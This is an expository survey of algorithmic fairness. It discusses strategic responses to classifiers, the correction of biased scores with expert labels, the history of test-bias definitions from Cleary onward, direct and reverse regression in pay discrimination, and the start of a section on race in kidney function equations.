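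The ranking stays the same only if all applicants turn effort into features at the same rate. Harris and colleagues' fairness result arose because applicants differ in this ability, for example through unequal access to coaching. The correction for selection therefore assumes away the inequality that made the true weights attractive. When several universities compete for the same applicants, they also have to coordinate their changes, which Vo and colleagues conclude requires a benevolent regulator. Their evidence, too, comes from simulated admissions.

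### When the algorithm changes the behaviour it measures

In Harris and colleagues' model, people's responses help the university measure a fixed relationship. Patty and Penn, the political scientists who use the term "algorithmic endogeneity", study the responses themselves. An algorithm that predicts whether people pay their taxes or train for a job can affect how many do.

This kind of endogeneity can create inequality without prediction error. Patty and Penn contrast research on algorithmic fairness, which usually takes people's relevant traits as given, with economic theories of statistical discrimination, which often treat traits such as skill as investments. In some of those theories, two groups start out identical and diverge only because of what employers and applicants believe about each other. Suppose an employer expects few women to be qualified and demands higher test scores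 from them. Fewer women then find training worthwhile, and 60 per cent of men but 30 per cent of women end up qualified. An algorithm that predicts exactly these rates has no gap in error between the groups, even if the employer measures qualifications perfectly.

Accuracy is a doubtful goal when people respond to the algorithm. Penn (2025), in *Optimal classification with endogenous behavior*, shows that a designer can maximise accuracy by changing how people behave, since a population is easier to classify when nearly everyone does the same thing. Equal error rates, however, gain a justification that they lack when behaviour is fixed. *Algorithmic Fairness with Feedback* calls an algorithm envy-free if nobody about to be classified would rather belong to another group. If decisions are yes-or-no and people's preferences do not depend on their group, an envy-free algorithm must have equal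 error rates. Roughly speaking, good behaviour then improves everyone's chances by the same amount.

Feedback also offers a way around the conflict between equal error rates and calibration, which arises when the outcome is more common in one group than in the other. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* proposes that the institution first equalise the error rates by randomising some decisions, then adjust the stakes (the size of the reward or penalty attached to a decision) until both groups behave alike.

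Imagine a tax authority that clears 80 per cent of honest taxpayers and 20 per cent of dishonest ones in both group A and group B. Honesty raises a person's chance of clearance by 60 percentage points. If clearance is worth 1,000 euros, people are honest whenever honesty costs them less than 600 euros, which is true of 70 per cent of group A but only 50 per cent of group B. As a result, 90 per cent of cleared taxpayers in group A are honest, compared with 80 per cent in group B. Suppose 70 per cent of group B would be honest if honesty were worth 900 euros to them. The authority can achieve this by making clearance worth 1,500 euros to members of group B. Both groups still have the same error rates, and clearance is now equally good evidence of honesty in each.

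The drawback is that the same decision is worth 1,000 euros to one taxpayer and 1,500 to another because they belong to different groups. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* compares this to fines that rise with income and to means-tested benefits, but leaves open whether such unequal stakes are justified.

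## Correcting a biased score from a few fair labels

Many institutions use scores from models they cannot change. An insurer that buys risk scores from another firm, for example, may have no say in the model's inputs or training, so it can only adjust the scores afterwards, which computer scientists call post-processing. Brotto and colleagues propose a way to do this when no instrument is available. Experts decide what the score should have been for a small number of people, and a neural network extends their judgments to everyone else.

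### A score with no outcome behind it

The proposal starts from the equation

Y(x) = φ*(x) + U(x), with E[U | x] ≠ 0,

where x stands for a person's characteristics, Y(x) is the algorithm's score, φ*(x) is the fair score and U(x) is the bias. Since Y is a prediction and not an outcome, U is the prediction error Ŷ − T, with the fair score as the target outcome T, and not the error term of a regression.

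An insurer therefore can't find U by comparing scores with claims. Suppose drivers in a poor district have more accidents because the roads there are bad, and the experts think drivers should not pay for bad roads. A score that predicts every claim correctly is then biased, and the fair score predicts too few claims.

The condition E[U | x] ≠ 0 covers more than discrimination. Because x includes every characteristic, the condition also holds if the algorithm gives too much weight to a driver's past accidents, which is a mistake but not obviously an unfair one. Brotto and colleagues assume that U is normally distributed, with a mean μ(x) and variance σ(x) that can both vary with x. The mean is the systematic bias they want to remove.

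### Age and wealth have no natural groups

The method is designed for continuous sensitive variables, such as age, wealth or the ethnic make-up of a district. Most fairness measures compare groups, so using them with a continuous variable requires choosing thresholds to divide it. A lender might compare applicants under 40 with older ones and find equal average errors, even though 45-year-olds score 5 points too high and 75-year-olds 5 points too low. *Fairness-Aware Learning for Continuous Attributes and Treatments* (Mary, Calauzènes and El Karoui, 2019) proposed a training penalty that works without such thresholds.

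Shilova, Malherbe and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness-Aware Grouping for Continuous Sensitive Variables*, show how much the choice of groups can matter. They measured skin tone by lightness and hue in 84,602 photographs of women and trained a model to predict the label "attractive", chosen as an illustration because the human annotations are known to be biased. Under a standard division into four skin-tone groups, one group appeared to do about as well as average. When an algorithm chose the boundaries to make the groups' results as different as possible, the corresponding group received the label about 20 percentage points less often than average.

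The skin-tone study applied group measures to a continuous variable, so Brotto and colleagues go too far when they write that this cannot be done. But any grouping can hide differences within a group. Their method avoids this problem by comparing each person's score with a fair score for the same person.

### What the experts supply

The experts supply fair scores for a few individuals. In the insurance example, interviewers would collect information such as profession, age and driving history from a small part of the population and assign each person interviewed a fair risk score. The experts also supply the distribution of fair scores in the whole population, meaning how many people should have each score, but not which people. If a small city has suspiciously many high risk scores, the experts would describe the distribution the city would have if the algorithm ignored place of residence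 or took it into account fairly.

The correction has two steps. The first is smoothing, which replaces each score with the average score of people with similar characteristics x, written φ̃(x). This removes much of the random part of the bias but not its mean. If the algorithm overrates people with a certain x by 4 points on average, their smoothed score is still about 4 points too high.

A neural network G then turns the smoothed score into the final one. Training chooses the network's parameters to minimise

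Σ (φ*(xᵢ) − G(φ̃(xᵢ)))² + λ W₁(P(φ*), P(G(φ̃))).

The sum runs over the people with expert scores and measures how far the network's scores are from the experts'. W₁ is the Wasserstein distance between the distribution of fair scores and the distribution of the network's scores for everyone. λ sets the weight of W₁.

### The right scores for the wrong people

The Wasserstein distance is the smallest average amount by which one would have to move the scores in one distribution to turn it into the other. For two lists of equal length, one sorts both lists, pairs the entries in order and averages the differences. Here are two models for three invented people:

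| | Fair score | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 2 | 3 | 8 |
| Ben | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Chloe | 8 | 10 | 2 |
| Wasserstein distance from the fair scores | | 1 | 0 |
| Mean squared error | | 1.7 | 24 |

Model B has the perfect distribution but swaps Ana's and Chloe's scores. Brotto and colleagues call this the permutation problem, which is why they also need individual labels. If the experts say Ana's fair score is 2, model B gets a penalty of (2 − 8)² = 36 and model A gets a penalty of 1.

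They also prove bounds on the two parts of the training objective. The best network's total squared error on the labelled people is at most λ times the Wasserstein distance of any network that reproduces all the expert scores exactly. With λ = 1 and a distance of 0.5, the squared errors of 100 labelled people would add up to at most 0.5, or 0.005 each on average. A similar bound applies to the distribution. Neither bound limits the error for an individual without a label, so the network could still treat unlabelled people as model B treats Ana and Chloe.

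### A simulation with one input

The first test uses 1,000 values of a single variable x, evenly spaced from −3 to 3, which could represent financial status. The fair score is x² and the bias averages 2x, with random noise around it. People at x = −3 and x = 3 both have a fair score of 9, but on average they get 3 and 15.

For comparison, Brotto and colleagues first tried instrumental regression. With 2 instruments the estimate was very different from the true curve, and with 10 or 25 it was closer but still imprecise. These results are hard to interpret because the formula that generates the instruments does not contain x, and the text does not explain how the instruments are related to x. If they are unrelated, they carry no information about the fair score, and if they are related, they would generally predict the bias of 2x as well as x. They would then violate exogeneity, just as any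 predictor of gender does at the company with the biased supervisors.

The network did much better, and in this test it needed no individual labels. The researchers smoothed each score over ten neighbours and trained the network on the Wasserstein distance alone, and it reproduced x² almost exactly. They then tested it on a range of x shifted by up to half a unit. They report an error of 53.576 over the 1,000 points and a mean squared error of about 0.005. The mean should be about 0.054, because the paper's other averages are the reported error divided by the number of points. That is still small compared with the original scores' mean squared bias of 12.

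But the comparison with instrumental regression was uneven. The network's target distribution came from all 1,000 true fair scores, so the only information missing was which person each score belonged to, whereas the instrumental regression used none of those scores.

The success without labels is also partly luck. A simpler correction would keep everyone's rank, giving the highest fair score to the person with the highest biased score, and so on down. Without the noise, people at x = 1 and x = −3 both have a biased score of 3. Two thirds of the population score below 3, and the fair score at that rank is 4, so both people would get 4, although their fair scores are 1 and 9. This correction has a Wasserstein distance of zero but a mean squared error of about 5.8. Nothing in the training objective steered the network towards the right answer rather than this one. Brotto and colleagues attribute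 the result to the smoothed score already being close enough to the fair one, but it was still about 6 points off at the ends of the range.

The same two people show that the network needs more information than the score, because no formula can turn a 3 into both 1 and 9. In the simulation, the network's layers have 1,000 neurons, the same as the number of people. This suggests that the network processes the whole population at once and can infer x from each person's place in the order. An insurer correcting one new customer's score would need a different design.

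### Two inputs and a few labels

With two inputs, individual labels became necessary. The population was a grid of 10,000 people, with 100 values of each variable, and the fair score was √(x₁² + x₂²), the distance from the centre of the grid. The average bias was 0.2x₁ + 0.2x₂ + x₁x₂, where the last term represents the disadvantage or advantage that comes from a combination of traits, such as age and wealth. Trained on the Wasserstein distance alone, the network found the right set of scores but swapped the scores of the upper and lower parts of the grid. When the researchers added the fair scores of 100 randomly chosen people, 1 per cent of the total, the mean squared error fell to about 0.0007 on the training grid and was about 0.01 on a shifted test grid.

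A second fair score, sin(x₁²) + cos(x₂²), rises and falls several times across the grid and was harder to recover. With the same number of labels, the error was 0.006 in training but more than 0.5 on the test grid.

The researchers also varied the number of labels and averaged the errors over ten runs:

| People with a fair label | Training error | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.710 | 0.909 |
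| 0.2% | 0.276 | 0.642 |
| 0.4% | 0.115 | 0.506 |
| 0.6% | 0.054 | 0.338 |
| 0.8% | 0.013 | 0.375 |
| 1.0% | 0.009 | 0.321 |

The training error almost disappears, but about a third of the test error remains, and the last 40 labels hardly reduce it. Brotto and colleagues do not say which function produced these figures, though they look more like results for the second one. Giving everyone the average fair score would produce an error on the original grid of about 0.73 for the first function and 0.88 for the second. So without labels the network did no better on the test grid than this constant score, and with 1 per cent of labels its error was still more than a third of the constant score's.

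A few labels work well partly because the fair scores are smooth. The network approximates a curve with short straight pieces, so one known point provides a good deal of information about nearby points. According to the paper, a fair score with sudden jumps, such as a rule that drivers pay less from their 25th birthday, could need many more labels. As in the first test, the fair distribution came from the true scores of all 10,000 people. An insurer with 100 expert scores would have to estimate the distribution from those 100 or get it from another source.

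### What the scores cannot decide

In the one-input test, the algorithm's average score is x² + 2x. The simulation defines x² as the fair score and 2x as the bias, but someone who saw only x and the scores could equally conclude that all of x² + 2x is fair. More data would make the estimated curve more precise but wouldn't help them choose between these two explanations.

The problem is general. For any function g,

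Y(x) = φ*(x) + U(x) = [φ*(x) + g(x)] + [U(x) − g(x)].

The first bracket is a new "fair" score and the second a new "bias", and together they produce the same data. Setting g equal to the average bias μ(x) makes the new bias average zero at every x. Brotto and colleagues acknowledge that φ* is "not well-defined" without further assumptions. In their method, those assumptions are the experts' labels and the assumed distribution. If the experts regarded x² + 2x as fair and supplied labels and a distribution to match, the same network would learn to leave the average scores unchanged.

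Other assumptions would also identify the fair score, such as requiring it to be uncorrelated with x. In the simulation, x² meets this condition because its high values occur equally at both ends of the range of x. An ordinary regression of the score on x then gives a slope of 2, and subtracting 2x leaves x² plus noise. This method needs no experts, neural network or fair distribution, but it would be wrong if all of x² + 2x were fair.

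The simulated fair scores also depend only on sensitive variables. This is odd, because Brotto and colleagues define sensitive variables as ones that should play no role in the decision. Under a strict reading of that definition, a fair score based only on wealth would be the same for everyone. Their insurance example allows a weaker reading, in which a sensitive variable may affect the score if its effect is fair, as the effect of age might be in predicting accidents. But then the experts have to decide how much of the variable's influence is fair, which is the hardest part of the problem.

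Real scores also use legitimate inputs, and the smoothing step could remove their effect. In the first simulation, people with nearly the same x differ only by noise, so averaging their scores does no harm. But suppose ten drivers are equally wealthy, and nine have clean records and scores of 10, while one has three accidents and a score of 30. Averaging over people of similar wealth gives all ten a score of 12. To avoid this, the insurer would have to average only over drivers who are also similar in accident history and every other legitimate input. With dozens of inputs, few drivers have such close matches.

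### Whose standard the experts apply

Brotto and colleagues compare the experts' scores to values in a "construct space", a term from *On the (im)possibility of fairness* (Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian, 2016). The construct space contains the qualities one would like to base a decision on, such as an applicant's ability, while the observed space contains measurements, such as test scores. Friedler and colleagues argue that the construct space cannot be observed, so anyone who wants to make fair decisions must make assumptions about it.

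Two assumptions are common about how measurements relate to the real qualities they are meant to capture. Under "what you see is what you get", the measurements reflect those qualities fairly well. Under "we're all equal", groups have nearly the same distribution of the real qualities, and differences in the measurements come from the way institutions measure them. The second assumption can also mean that groups differ, but because of circumstances that should not count. *Avoiding Disparity Amplification under Different Worldviews* (2018) uses the same two assumptions to discuss reoffending, which courts know about only from their records.

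The small city has many high risk scores. A panel of experts who trust the records would leave most of them alone, while a panel that assumes the city's drivers are as safe as drivers elsewhere would give it the score distribution of a larger city. Both panels could work carefully from the same files, and the network would reproduce either panel's scores.

Experts can also disagree about which quality matters. Friedler and colleagues mention a college that might look for ability at the time of application, innate potential, or what applicants would have achieved with equal class backgrounds. The same applicant can have a different fair score under each aim. If half the labels in the one-input simulation came from experts who favour x² and half from experts who favour x² + 2x, a smooth fit would be near x² + x, which neither group favours.

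Such disagreements may not be rare. In *Whose Preferences?*, Lerner, Dorner and colleagues (2024) collected people's judgments about whether a content moderation system treats pairs of comments fairly, and studied how the judgments vary with characteristics such as age, race and political stance. They warn against expecting different people to give similar feedback. If the labels come from a narrow group, the method will apply that group's view to the whole population. Experts may also share the bias they are supposed to correct. For example, the new assessors might be as prejudiced as the company's supervisors. The network would then fit their labels well and show no sign of a problem.

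Brotto and colleagues see relying on experts as an advantage. Most methods fix a definition of fairness in advance, such as equal score distributions, whereas theirs learns the standard from the people entrusted with setting it. They argue that this makes the algorithm more accountable and easier to explain. Their defence is reasonable, since every correction needs an outside standard and labels at least leave a record that critics can examine. But a list of 100 scores does not include the experts' reasons. An insurer would also need those reasons to explain a corrected score to a customer, along with an account of how the network extended them to someone the experts never saw.

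The network can also adapt when the standard of fairness changes. The researchers tested this by replacing the fair score three times during training. Each time, the error jumped and then fell quickly. A harder series of functions needed twice as much training but no more labels. However, the network was given new fair scores at each change. In practice, someone would first have to notice that the old standard was out of date and then commission new labels.

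### Later work

The 2024 paper leaves tests on real data to future research. Brotto's doctoral thesis, *Inverse problems applied to blind source separation and fair machine learning*, also evaluates the fairness method on synthetic data. Several related studies have since used real data, but with a different standard of fairness or a different kind of correction.

Shilova and colleagues corrected the "attractive" predictions by shifting the scores of each of their skin-tone groups towards a common distribution. This method aims at statistical parity and needs no expert scores. A measure of dependence between predictions and skin tone fell from 0.126 to 0.039 with their groups, but only to 0.095 with the six groups of the Fitzpatrick scale, a standard classification of skin tone. Accuracy fell from 79.3 to 78.1 per cent, but it was measured against the biased annotations, so some of the drop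 may be an improvement.

*ABCFair* (2024) shows that such figures can mislead. It compares fairness methods on school performance data that contain both a biased and an unbiased label. Methods that balanced accuracy and fairness better on the biased labels did worse on the unbiased ones. Researchers could also use this kind of data to test the expert-label method on real people, by giving the network a few of the unbiased labels and checking its results against the rest.

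*ProbLog4Fairness* (2025) uses similar information in a more transparent way. The analyst writes probabilistic rules that describe how the bias arises. A lender might assume that past loan decisions were always correct for one group but sometimes wrongly negative for another. The probabilities come from expert knowledge or from a small sample with both biased and unbiased labels. The correction depends on the rules being accurate, but a critic can dispute a written rule more easily than a neural network's parameters.

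*Directly Optimizing Mean Demographic Parity for Nonlinear Regression* (Petrulionyte, Mairal and Arbel, 2026), the most recent work on continuous variables, returns to a fixed standard. It requires the average prediction to be the same at every value of the sensitive variables, which is the weaker form of statistical parity. The method trains two models together. One predicts the outcome, and the other uses only the sensitive variables to estimate the first model's average prediction. Training lowers the predictions where that average is above the overall mean and raises them where it is below. On data adapted from 21 public datasets, and on crime data with ten continuous demographic variables, the method balanced accuracy and parity as well as or better than earlier methods.

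Brotto and colleagues measure unfairness as the variance of the average prediction across values of the sensitive variables. In the one-input simulation, that variance is 19.2 for the biased score and 7.2 for x², the score they treat as fair. A score that met the parity standard exactly would have a variance of zero and, with x as the only input, would be 3 for everyone.

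## Test scores, pay and the direction of the regression

Psychologists defined bias by prediction errors in the 1960s, long before anyone applied the idea to machine learning. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 outlawed racial discrimination by American employers and federally funded universities, and critics soon asked whether entrance and hiring tests violated it. *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness* (Hutchinson and Mitchell, 2018) traces the research that followed. Economists faced the same problem a decade later in lawsuits over pay. Both groups found that swapping the predictor and the outcome can reverse the apparent direction of a bias.

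### Cleary's definition

*Test Bias* (Cleary, 1966), a report that became a journal article in 1968, calls a test biased for a subgroup if "consistent nonzero errors of prediction are made for members of the subgroup". T. Anne Cleary, who worked at the American testing organisation Educational Testing Service, added that the word "unfair" might fit best when the prediction is too low. To apply the definition, an analyst fits one regression line for everybody that predicts later performance from test scores, then checks whether members of some group regularly end up above or below it. This check shows whether prediction errors differ between groups when measured against the observed label, which in Cleary's study was college grades.

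Data were hard to find because most colleges kept no record of race, and administrators tended to overestimate how many Black students they had. At one college, Cleary had two judges classify students by race from their identification photographs, with a third to settle disagreements, and checked the result against a list from the NAACP, a civil rights organisation. She ended up with data from three colleges. At the two in the east, the regression lines for Black and white students did not differ significantly. At the third, in the southwest, the common line overpredicted Black students' grades, so by her definition the SAT was slightly biased in their favour. Cleary warned that three colleges could not support a general conclusion. With so few Black students in each, small differences would also have been hard to detect.

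### What later studies found

Most later studies of admissions tests agreed with the result from the southwest. The largest dataset, from the College Board, which runs the SAT, covers more than 475,000 students who entered 176 colleges between 2006 and 2008. *Differential Prediction Generalization in College Admissions Testing* (Aguinis, Culpepper and Pierce, 2016) used it to compare the first-year grades, on a 0–4 scale, of students with equal SAT scores and school grades. On average, women earned 0.15 points more than men, Black students earned 0.19 less than white students, and Hispanic students earned 0.10 less than white students. A common regression line therefore underpredicts women's grades and overpredicts those of Black and Hispanic students.

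Colleges differ widely around these averages. At one college, the regression lines for Black and white students almost coincided. At many others, Aguinis and colleagues found errors of up to a quarter of a grade point in either direction, and statistical artefacts such as small samples did not explain all of the variation. Aguinis and Culpepper (2023) reanalysed the same data in *Improving Our Understanding of Predictive Bias in Testing* and found that a model with separate intercepts and slopes for each ethnic group fitted better than a common line in every college cohort. This shows that the lines differ, though the differences may be small.

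The most recent large study, *Standardized Test Scores and Academic Performance at Ivy Plus Colleges* (Friedman, Sacerdote and colleagues, 2025), covers a few very selective universities. It reports that test scores do not underpredict the grades of students from less advantaged backgrounds, and that they predict first-year college grades four times better than high school grades do. Like all such studies, it includes college grades only for admitted students.

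Research on hiring tests is less settled. A 2020 study by Berry and colleagues estimated that cognitive tests underpredict the job performance of Hispanic workers by 0.21 standard deviations. Berry later worked with Sackett and Zhang on *Challenging Conclusions About Predictive Bias Against Hispanic Test Takers in Personnel Selection* (2023), which used 119 studies and found overprediction instead, depending on the statistical corrections applied. Test scores may vary less among the people hired than among all applicants, and the dispute is partly about whether to correct for this when researchers do not know how the employer hired.

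The cause of the error is usually unclear, even where its direction is known. Mbekeani and Koretz point out in *Differential Prediction for Disadvantaged Students and Schools* that earlier studies didn't separate differences between students from differences between their schools. Black and Hispanic students may do worse than predicted partly because they attended high schools whose graduates of every race do worse than predicted. Another possible cause is noise in the test, which produces a gap even if every person and institution treats the groups identically.

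### Noise without unfair treatment

Suppose that ability A averages 0 in one group and 1 in the other, and call them group 0 and group 1. The test score X and later performance Y both equal ability plus random noise:

X = A + E and Y = A + V.

Within each group, A, E and V are independent and normally distributed, each with a variance of 1. Ability therefore accounts for half the variance in test scores within a group, which psychologists call a reliability of 0.5.

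Consider two people who both score 1. In group 1 that is an average score, so the best estimate of this person's ability is 1. In group 0 it is well above average, and some of the excess is probably luck, so the best estimate is 0.5. In general, the estimate gives half the weight to the person's score and half to the average m of the group:

E[A | X, group] = 0.5X + 0.5m.

Since V averages zero, the same formula predicts performance. At every test score, group 1 performs 0.5 better than group 0 on average.

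But X and Y are defined identically apart from their noise, so the argument also works in reverse. Among people whose performance is 1, the average test score is 1 in group 1 and 0.5 in group 0. Two critics can therefore describe the same people correctly and still disagree about the test. One can say that it overrates group 0, because its members perform worse than others with the same score. The other can say that it underrates group 0, because its members score lower than others who perform equally well.

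Cleary's method would support the first critic. If the groups are equal in size, the common line is Y = 0.22 + 0.56X. It overpredicts performance by 0.22 on average in group 0 and underpredicts it by 0.22 in group 1, a group error gap of −0.44 (group 1 minus group 0). The gap is slightly smaller in magnitude than 0.5 because the common line is steeper than the line within each group and so accounts for part of the difference between the groups.

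The coefficient on the sensitive variable can be biased even if that variable is uncorrelated with the error term. Substituting X − E for ability gives Y = X + (V − E). The true coefficient is 1 on the test score X and 0 on group membership S, and the error term V − E averages zero in both groups. The test score is endogenous because it contains the noise E, which is also part of the error term. When an analyst regresses Y on X and S, the coefficient on X falls to 0.5 and the coefficient on S rises to 0.5, an example of the smearing that Greene describes.

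A second test on another day could serve as an instrument. It would measure the same ability with independent noise, so it would correlate with the first score but not with V − E within either group. Using it together with S would recover the true coefficients of 1 and 0. The ordinary regression would still predict better, as in the schooling example.

The size of the gap depends on the reliability r. If ability affects performance equally in both groups and the noise is unrelated to anything else, the gap at equal scores is

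β(1 − r)(m₁ − m₀),

where β is the effect of ability on performance and m₁ and m₀ are the groups' average abilities. This is a special case of a formula from Aguinis and Culpepper. Real tests are much less noisy than the one in the example. The SAT sections in the College Board data had reliabilities of about 0.9. If the difference between two groups' true scores were worth 0.4 grade points, noise of that size would produce a gap of 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04 points, far below the 0.19 observed for Black students.

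Reliability in this sense covers only the noise that would change if a student took a similar test again. It leaves out relevant factors that the test doesn't measure. Aguinis and Culpepper mention omitted variables such as students' opportunities to learn, the academic advice they receive and the difficulty of their college courses. Reliability can also differ between groups, which makes the slopes differ. If reliability were 0.5 in one group and 0.4 in the other, an extra point on the test would predict 0.5 points of performance in the first and 0.4 in the second.

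### Equal qualifications or equal pay

The same example can describe pay, with an employee's qualifications in place of the test score, pay in place of performance, men as group 1 and women as group 0. Men earn 0.5 more than equally qualified women, which looks like discrimination against women. But men are also better qualified by 0.5 than women who earn the same, which looks like discrimination against men. In court, a plaintiff could cite the first figure and the employer could cite the second.

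Direct regression predicts pay from qualifications and gender, while reverse regression predicts qualifications from pay and gender. *Reverse Regression and Salary Discrimination* (Goldberger, 1984) collects several real cases in which the two gave conflicting results. In the 1960 American census, white men with four years of high school had a median income of $5,529, compared with $3,735 for non-white men. Yet among men who earned between $5,000 and $6,000, white men had a median of 11.4 years of schooling and non-white men 10.4. At the University of Illinois, male academics earned about $2,000 more than women with the same number of publications, but women had published about two fewer articles in five years than men on the same salary.

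The best-known example is Conway and Roberts's (1983) study of 274 employees of a Chicago bank. Men earned about 16 per cent more than women with the same education, experience and age. In the reverse regression, men and women with equal pay had almost the same qualifications. Expressed in terms of pay, the difference was an advantage of about 3 per cent for men, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Conway and Roberts argued that direct regression is a poor measure of discrimination because a statistician sees only some of the qualifications that matter for a job. If men also have more of the unrecorded qualifications, gender acts as a proxy for them in the regression.

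Goldberger objected that an incomplete list of qualifications is not necessarily a noisy one. The table compares three imaginary employers who pay men and women of equal productivity the same on average. In each case, men's qualifications and productivity both average 1, and women's both average 0. All the variances are chosen as in the test example.

| How pay arises | Men's extra pay at equal qualifications | Men's extra qualifications at equal pay |
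|---|---|---|
| Qualifications are a noisy sign of productivity, and pay matches productivity exactly | 0.5 | 0 |
| Qualifications raise productivity, and the employer also sees other things that do not depend on gender | 0 | 0.5 |
| Qualifications and pay are both noisy signs of productivity | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Direct regression gives the right answer for the second employer, even though qualifications explain only half the variance in pay within each gender. It requires that whatever else the employer knows about productivity averages the same for men and women with equal recorded qualifications. Reverse regression gives the right answer for the first employer, but it requires that qualifications be only indicators of productivity, with noise unrelated to gender, and that pay have no random component. Both regressions give the wrong answer for the third employer.

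An outsider cannot tell from pay and qualifications alone which kind of employer produced the data. The third employer neither overpays nor underpays men, but an analyst who trusts direct regression concludes from its figures that men are overpaid by 0.5. Another who trusts reverse regression finds that expected qualifications equal 0.5 times pay, plus 0.5 for men. Men would then need 1 more in pay to match women with the same qualifications, so this analyst concludes that men are underpaid by 1. A larger sample would not help, because with suitable variances all three kinds of employer produce exactly the same distribution of pay and qualifications for each gender.

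### When the data can rule out a model

If years of schooling, experience and other qualifications are all signs of a single underlying productivity, then a separate reverse regression for each should imply the same pay gap, apart from sampling error. Goldberger based a test on this. The bank's six qualifications gave very different estimates, but chance could have produced the differences, so the test did not reject reverse regression. This is weak support because only 37 of the employees were women. The test did reject reverse regression in a national sample of 4,542 people, where the test statistic was 172 for gender and 122 for race, and anything above 6 would have been surprising. Goldberger called the reverse regressions from that sample useless as measures of discrimination.

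*Employment Discrimination* (Green and Ferber, 1984) applied the same approach to academic salaries at a large university and obtained 11 statistically inconsistent estimates of discrimination. This is evidence against reverse regression in that case, but it does not show that direct regression is right, because men could still have had more of some qualification that the university valued and the researchers did not record.

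Goldberger showed that the two regressions need not give an upper and a lower limit on the true premium. In an example with two qualifications, both recorded with error, the employer paid men a premium of 1. Direct regression estimated 2.33 and reverse regression 1.27, so both estimates were too high.

Conway and Roberts also made an ethical argument that does not depend on any of these models. They held that whether equally paid men and women are equally qualified is a legitimate question about fairness in its own right. Goldberger set this argument aside because he was testing only whether reverse regression recovers the premium an employer pays for being a man. A later defence, *Wage discrimination: The case for reverse regression*, argues that choosing between the methods is fundamentally a choice of assumptions about how employers set wages and what the unexplained residual contains.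 That seems right if the goal is to measure a premium, and evidence about how the employer actually sets pay could help, but it would not settle whether a court should compare equally qualified people or equally paid ones.

### Cleary's rivals

Psychologists had already had a similar dispute. In 1971 Robert Thorndike objected that Cleary's definition ignored how colleges and employers use a test. He proposed that the number of people selected from each group be proportional to the number who would succeed. In 1973 Nancy Cole proposed that people who would succeed should have the same chance of selection whatever their group. That year Robert Linn described, but did not endorse, a requirement that the people selected succeed at the same rate in every group.

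The test example shows how far apart these definitions are. Suppose that a college admits everyone who scores at least 1 and counts performance of at least 1 as success. For 1,000 applicants from each group, the expected results are:

| | Group 0 | Group 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Would succeed | 240 | 500 |
| Admitted | 240 | 500 |
| Admitted and would succeed | 113 | 333 |
| Share of potential successes admitted | 47% | 67% |
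| Share of admitted applicants who succeed | 47% | 67% |

By Thorndike's definition, the college's policy is fair. By Cole's, it is unfair to group 0, because that group's capable applicants are less likely to get in. By Linn's, it favours group 0, because that group's admitted applicants are less likely to succeed. By Cleary's, the test also favours group 0.

The remedies also move group 0's cutoff in opposite directions. To meet Cole's condition without changing group 1's cutoff, the college would have to lower group 0's cutoff from 1 to about 0.36, which would admit about 400 of the group's 1,000 applicants. If the college instead required the same predicted performance from everyone, using the correct line for each group, it would have to raise group 0's cutoff to 2, which would admit only 79.

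Richard Darlington put several of these ideas on a single scale in 1971 by asking how strongly test scores should correlate with group membership. In the example, group membership has a correlation of 0.33 with performance, and the test has a correlation of 0.56 with performance. Darlington's version of each definition then requires a different correlation between group and test:

- **Cleary's definition:** 0.33 / 0.56 = 0.6. Errors in predicting performance from the test are then uncorrelated with group membership.
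- **Thorndike's definition:** 0.33, the same as the correlation between group and performance.
- **No link between group and test at equal performance:** 0.33 × 0.56 = 0.19. This is the condition behind reverse regression, and Cole's definition is related to it.
- **Equal average scores:** 0.

The actual correlation is 0.33, so the test meets only Thorndike's condition. Cleary's definition requires the two groups' scores to be further apart than they are. The first three conditions coincide only if the test predicts performance perfectly or performance is uncorrelated with group membership. Thorndike's condition lies between the other two, but Darlington warned that "a compromise may end up satisfying nobody".

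Hutchinson and Mitchell point out that several of these definitions reappeared in machine learning about forty years later. Cole's definition is now called equality of opportunity, a weaker form of equal error rates, and Cleary's is closely related to calibration. Psychologists therefore knew in 1971 about a version of the conflict that computer scientists proved in 2016 and 2017.

### Choosing what to hold fixed

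The definitions differ in what they hold fixed. Cleary held the test score fixed, Cole held success fixed, and a rule requiring equal average scores holds nothing fixed. A college can use its records to measure the gap under each definition, but not to decide which definition is fair. The parties may also have different interests. A college that worries about students dropping out cares how people with a given score perform. A capable applicant cares about the chance that capable people get in. Similarly, a defendant who would not reoffend cares about the chance that such people get a low risk score.

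Darlington justified holding performance fixed by arguing that a person's ability affects the test score and not the reverse. Hunter and Schmidt replied that researchers do not observe ability. They usually have a proxy such as college grades four years later, which cannot have caused an entrance score. The proxy may also be worse than the test. Thorndike complained that the earlier discussion had assumed a perfectly reliable and unbiased measure of performance. Hutchinson and Mitchell suggest that the SAT may be biased, but less so than college grades. Random noise in grades would not change the gap in grades between groups with equal test scores, but it would widen the gap in test scores between groups with equal grades.

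By the mid-1970s, several of the researchers had concluded that their disagreement was about values. Darlington suggested that institutions openly state the weight they give to group membership. They would choose a number k, which the data do not determine, add it to or subtract it from one group's performance, and look for the test that best predicts the adjusted figure. Melvin Novick and Nancy Petersen likewise proposed that institutions assign explicit values to the possible outcomes, including reducing disadvantage, and maximise the expected total. Research on statistical definitions of test fairness largely stopped after a special journal issue on the subject in 1976. In 2001, Cole wrote that this research had produced no generally accepted way to decide whether a test is fair.

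In 1981, the United States Employment Service began, without public debate, to rank job applicants within their own ethnic group, which gives every group the same distribution of scores. The practice, known as race-norming, became highly controversial, and Congress banned it in the Civil Rights Act of 1991.

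## Kidney function equations with and without race

The standard equation American doctors used to estimate kidney function from a routine blood test gave Black patients a higher estimate than other patients with the same test result. In 2021, thirty years after American employers had to stop adjusting test scores for race, a version without race began to replace it. Comparing the two equations shows how removing a sensitive variable changes a score's errors. The evidence is unusually good because researchers can also measure kidney function directly and compare the estimates with something very close to the target outcome.

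### Estimating filtration from creatinine

Doctors assess kidney function by the glomerular filtration rate, the volume of blood plasma the kidneys filter per minute, adjusted to a standard body size. A rate below 60 ml per minute can indicate chronic kidney disease. American patients can start to accumulate waiting time for a transplant when their rate falls below 20, according to *Care of Adults with Advanced Chronic Kidney Disease*.

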